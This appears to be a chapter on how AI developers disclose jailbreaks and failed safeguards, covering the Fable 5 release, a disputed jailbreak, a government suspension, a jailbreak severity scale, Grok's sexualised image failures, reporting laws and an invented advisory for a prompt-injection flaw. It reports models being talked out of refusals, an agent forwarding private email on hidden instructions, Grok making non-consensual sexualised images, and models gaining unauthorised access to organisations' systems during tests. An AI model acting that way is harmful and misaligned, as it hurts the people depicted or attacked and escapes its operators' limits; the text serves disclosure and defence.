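Fable 5 shows what can happen when a developer, a government and the public have no agreed way to describe a jailbreak. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, offered to selected organisations. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reported that more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had tested the safeguards internally and through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the flaws they find.

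The claim was informative but limited. If testers found universal jailbreaks at random and at a constant rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be compatible with one about every 330 hours, by the rule of three. Once the model was public, 200 enthusiasts spending five hours each could match those 1,000 hours in a weekend, although an expert's hour is worth more than a hobbyist's. Anthropic later cited thousands of hours of testing in total, including work by the US government and the UK AI Security Institute, but neither that total nor the original 1,000 hours is a success rate.

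Different audiences could also take "no universal jailbreak" to mean quite different things.

| Audience | What they could take it to mean | What the tests supported |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Nobody can misuse the model | No tester had found one method that opened up a wide range of harmful tasks |
| People who break models as a hobby | Anthropic thinks nobody can jailbreak it | Anthropic expected people to find narrower methods |
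| Officials | Any bypass shows that the safeguards have failed | A narrow bypass was consistent with the claim |
| Business customers | The safeguards won't need to change | Nothing about future changes or false positives |

News coverage encouraged the broadest reading of what the safeguards could do. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) described safeguards that "prevent everyday coders from using the model to hack infrastructure". Readers of that sentence would be surprised by any jailbreak, even though Anthropic had written at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

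Shortly after the release, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator claimed to have "liberated" Fable 5 and posted screenshots of outputs on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. It said that some of the outputs came from another model, that the rest contained only public information, and that Pliny had talked the model out of its refusals without defeating the separate classifiers.

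Anthropic had a good case that the outputs did little harm, but its case for refusing to call the method a jailbreak was poor. Three weeks later, it defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, and it counted training the model to decline as one of those safeguards. It also introduced a category of "minor" jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that are very unlikely to be harmful. If it had used that category from the start, it could have accepted Pliny's account and disputed only how serious the jailbreak was.

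The dispute with the government was far more damaging. On 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. It couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The company argued that recalling a commercial model over such a finding would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to everyone.

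The finding was the bypass described earlier, which Amazon researchers had used to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic found that many weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could match the one piece of exploit code Fable 5 had written. Anthropic's statement of 12 June mentioned only the identification of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Its fuller account on 30 June also mentioned the exploit code. The code probably added little danger, but it was the detail most likely to worry an official, and omitting it made the first account look more reassuring than the second.

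The government's critics have the stronger argument about procedure, because an order that removes a product used by hundreds of millions of people should come with evidence that the company can examine. But officials had some reason for concern. Three days after launch, they learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model whose twin Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release, and they had no accepted scale for judging the report. On 26 June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, called for the government to collect jailbreak reports in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also proposed monthly meetings between developers, the National Security Agency and CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI.

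The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. At a 99% block rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still get through at least once about 63% of the time. Anthropic said that when the classifier missed an attempt, the model might give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The harm a missed attempt could do matters more than the exact block rate. Anthropic also disclosed that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

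The redeployment post worked well as a security advisory. Anthropic named the affected model and the finder, explained the severity, described the fix and its side effects, and told researchers where to send new findings. But Anthropic didn't say how many attempts the 99% figure was based on. Readers also had to rely on Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which was that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

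Assurances based on outside testing also apply only to the version tested. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported in September that the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release. Mythos 5.1 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.1, so Anthropic could no longer cite the institute's work on Fable 5 as evidence about the new model.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

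After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes it as explicitly modelled on CVSS. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0, for findings that are merely informational, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes and add up the results:

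| Axis | What raises the score | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output that greatly speeds up experts | Output that existing tools could produce, or that an expert has to sort through |
| Breadth | The technique works on many targets and kinds of attack | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | It works on the first or second try with little skill | It takes skilled prompting and many retries |
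| Discoverability | The technique is public or easy to find | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter has kept it secret |

If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the finding is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total sets the minimum level. Reviewers can raise the level, for example when no fix will be ready soon or when the jailbreak could be combined with another, but they can't go below the minimum. This prevents a developer from arguing down the result of a high total afterwards, though the developer can still give low scores on the axes.

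Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw disclosed in December 2021 in very widely used software. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and used it to find Log4Shell before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have been serious. A jailbreak that leads a model to find the same flaw today is CJS-0, because every security scanner detects it. Anthropic points out that the model's behaviour is the same in both cases and only the available tools have changed.

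This is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but a level should be reported with the date of its assessment. The floor applies to one assessment, so a later assessment of the same technique can produce a lower level. It can also produce a higher one, because a technique scores zero for discoverability while it is secret and the full amount once someone publishes it. CVSS keeps the lasting features of a flaw in a base score, separate from the measures that change over time. CJS combines them, so readers can't tell from a low level alone whether a jailbreak is mild or is still secret.

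Adding the scores on the four axes hides other differences. A jailbreak with a capability gain of 4 and zeros elsewhere has the same total as one that scores 1 on every axis. The first could give an expert a dangerous new attack, while the second gives many people a little help. Reviewers can raise the level of the first, but publishing all four scores would show readers the difference.

Measuring against existing tools also makes one company's rating depend on its competitors' safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that, in tests, FAR.AI could jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for less than $300 each, but the safeguards of GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 withstood the attacks. If a poorly protected model can already help with an attack, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better protected model may be rated close to zero. The extra harm is small in that case,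 but the public might think the low rating means the safeguard is strong.

Anthropic also stood to benefit from the rule. It says the Amazon technique gave attackers nothing that weaker models couldn't, so the finding that led to the suspension would probably be rated CJS-0. The rule is still reasonable, since a government should care most about what a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. But Gleave's complaint that companies dispute severity suggests that someone other than the developer should score jailbreaks.

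In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, proposed its own rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) describes it as similar to CVSS, with grades for capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. Those criteria closely resemble Anthropic's. Officials could more easily trust a rating backed by several competitors, particularly if the companies publish the grades of real findings, including embarrassing ones. CJS covers only cybersecurity, so developers would need another scale to rate a failed prompt injection filter, perhaps one like the action-based scale for agents.

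### When an announced fix does not hold

In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent, including some of children. X first allowed only paying subscribers to request images from Grok's account on the network. On 14 January it said it had taken technical measures to stop that account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, and that the restriction applied to all users.

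Reuters then had nine reporters upload fully clothed photographs of themselves and one another and ask the Grok chatbot for sexualised versions. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%), often after the reporters had told it that the person had not consented or was vulnerable. In late January, it complied with 29 of 43 (67%), but with so few requests the difference could be due to chance.

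Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was producing fewer such images than before. X's announcement may therefore have been accurate about the account but misleading about Grok, which people could also use through a separate app and website. A woman worried about her photographs needed to know whether anyone could still use Grok to alter them. X could have told her by listing every place where Grok made images and saying which ones had the restriction. It could also have tested the fix on a few hundred requests and published the results.

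Even a careful first notice may be incomplete. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* that its models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during tests. It explained what had happened, how, and what it was changing, and promised to update the post if any details changed. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts of the tests, but the search missed some in which the model also had internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January.

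Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explained the error. The company had widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. It had also notified all the organisations affected. Anthropic was right to publish in July, since waiting for the larger search would have delayed the news by weeks. A reader who saved the July post would still believe there were three incidents, so a correction should appear at the top of the original notice as well as in any new one.

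### What the law requires developers to report

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing, incident reporting and incident response, and warns that a system designed for one may work poorly for the others. Most of the new laws concern incident reporting, which means telling a government after something serious has happened.

| Law | What a company must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
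|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | State authorities |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, reporting rules from September 2026 | Flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72 hours, final report later | National security teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, and affected users |

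SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals its weights, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls. A jailbreak that hurts nobody usually doesn't qualify, so the law would probably not have required a report on the Amazon finding. The law also exempts incident reports from public records requests, so customers may learn only what appears in the state's anonymised yearly summary.

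The Cyber Resilience Act is more useful to customers because it also requires the company to inform affected users and, where necessary, tell them how to protect themselves. It covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, so it probably applies to a browser with a built-in agent. It may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The duty to report a flaw begins when an attacker exploits it, so a discovery by friendly researchers doesn't trigger it. Regulators will have to decide whether a model's tendency to obey hidden text is a flaw in the product or a known limitation of the technology.

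Developers that do only what these laws require will often leave users uninformed. For example, an office manager whose agent forwards one confidential contract suffers a real loss, but one far short of a catastrophe.

### An advisory template for a failed safeguard

The example below continues the story of Tern, with an invented flaw and invented results.

| Fill in | Example |
|---|---|
| Notice number, date published and date revised | TERN-2026-03, published 26 November 2026, revised 1 December |
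| What failed, and what an attacker could do | The filter missed hidden instructions in some webmail messages. An attacker could make the agent forward private email |
| Who was exposed, where and when | People who let the Tern 2.1 app read webmail between 20 and 26 November |
| Who was not exposed, and why | People who kept the agent signed out of email. The API never had this filter, so customers there should still plan for an 18% attack success rate |
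| Severity | High: one message could be enough to expose a mailbox. The technique is not public |
| Known harm, and how we looked | Three accounts show signs of an attack, and we have told their owners. Our logs may not show every case |
| What to do now | Check your sent mail for those dates. Keep the agent signed out of email unless a task needs it |
| Fix, with results before and after | We updated the filter on 26 November. The attack worked in 92 of 200 attempts before the update and 4 of 200 after it |
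| What remains | Reworded versions of the attack may work more often |
| Side effects | The filter now blocks more harmless newsletters |
| Who found it | An independent researcher, named with permission |
| Earlier claims we have changed | We have withdrawn the figure of 6 in 1,000 until we repeat the November test |
| Revision history | 1 December: corrected the start of the exposure from 22 to 20 November |

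The line about who was not exposed needs particular care. In a VEX document, Tern's developer could truthfully mark the API "not affected", because the faulty filter doesn't run there. A business that uses the API might then conclude that its product is safe, even though the product has no filter at all.

Few consumers will read the full advisory, so the developer should also send a short message to everyone who was exposed:

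> Between 20 and 26 November, our filter missed some hidden instructions in email. If you let the agent read your email on those days, check your sent folder for messages you didn't write. We have updated the filter, but some attacks may still work. Keep the agent signed out of email when you don't need it there.

The developer should send the message in the app as well as by email, because an attacker who controlled the agent may have been able to delete messages from the inbox. It should also correct the notice on the settings screen the same day, or new users will rely on a figure it has already withdrawn.
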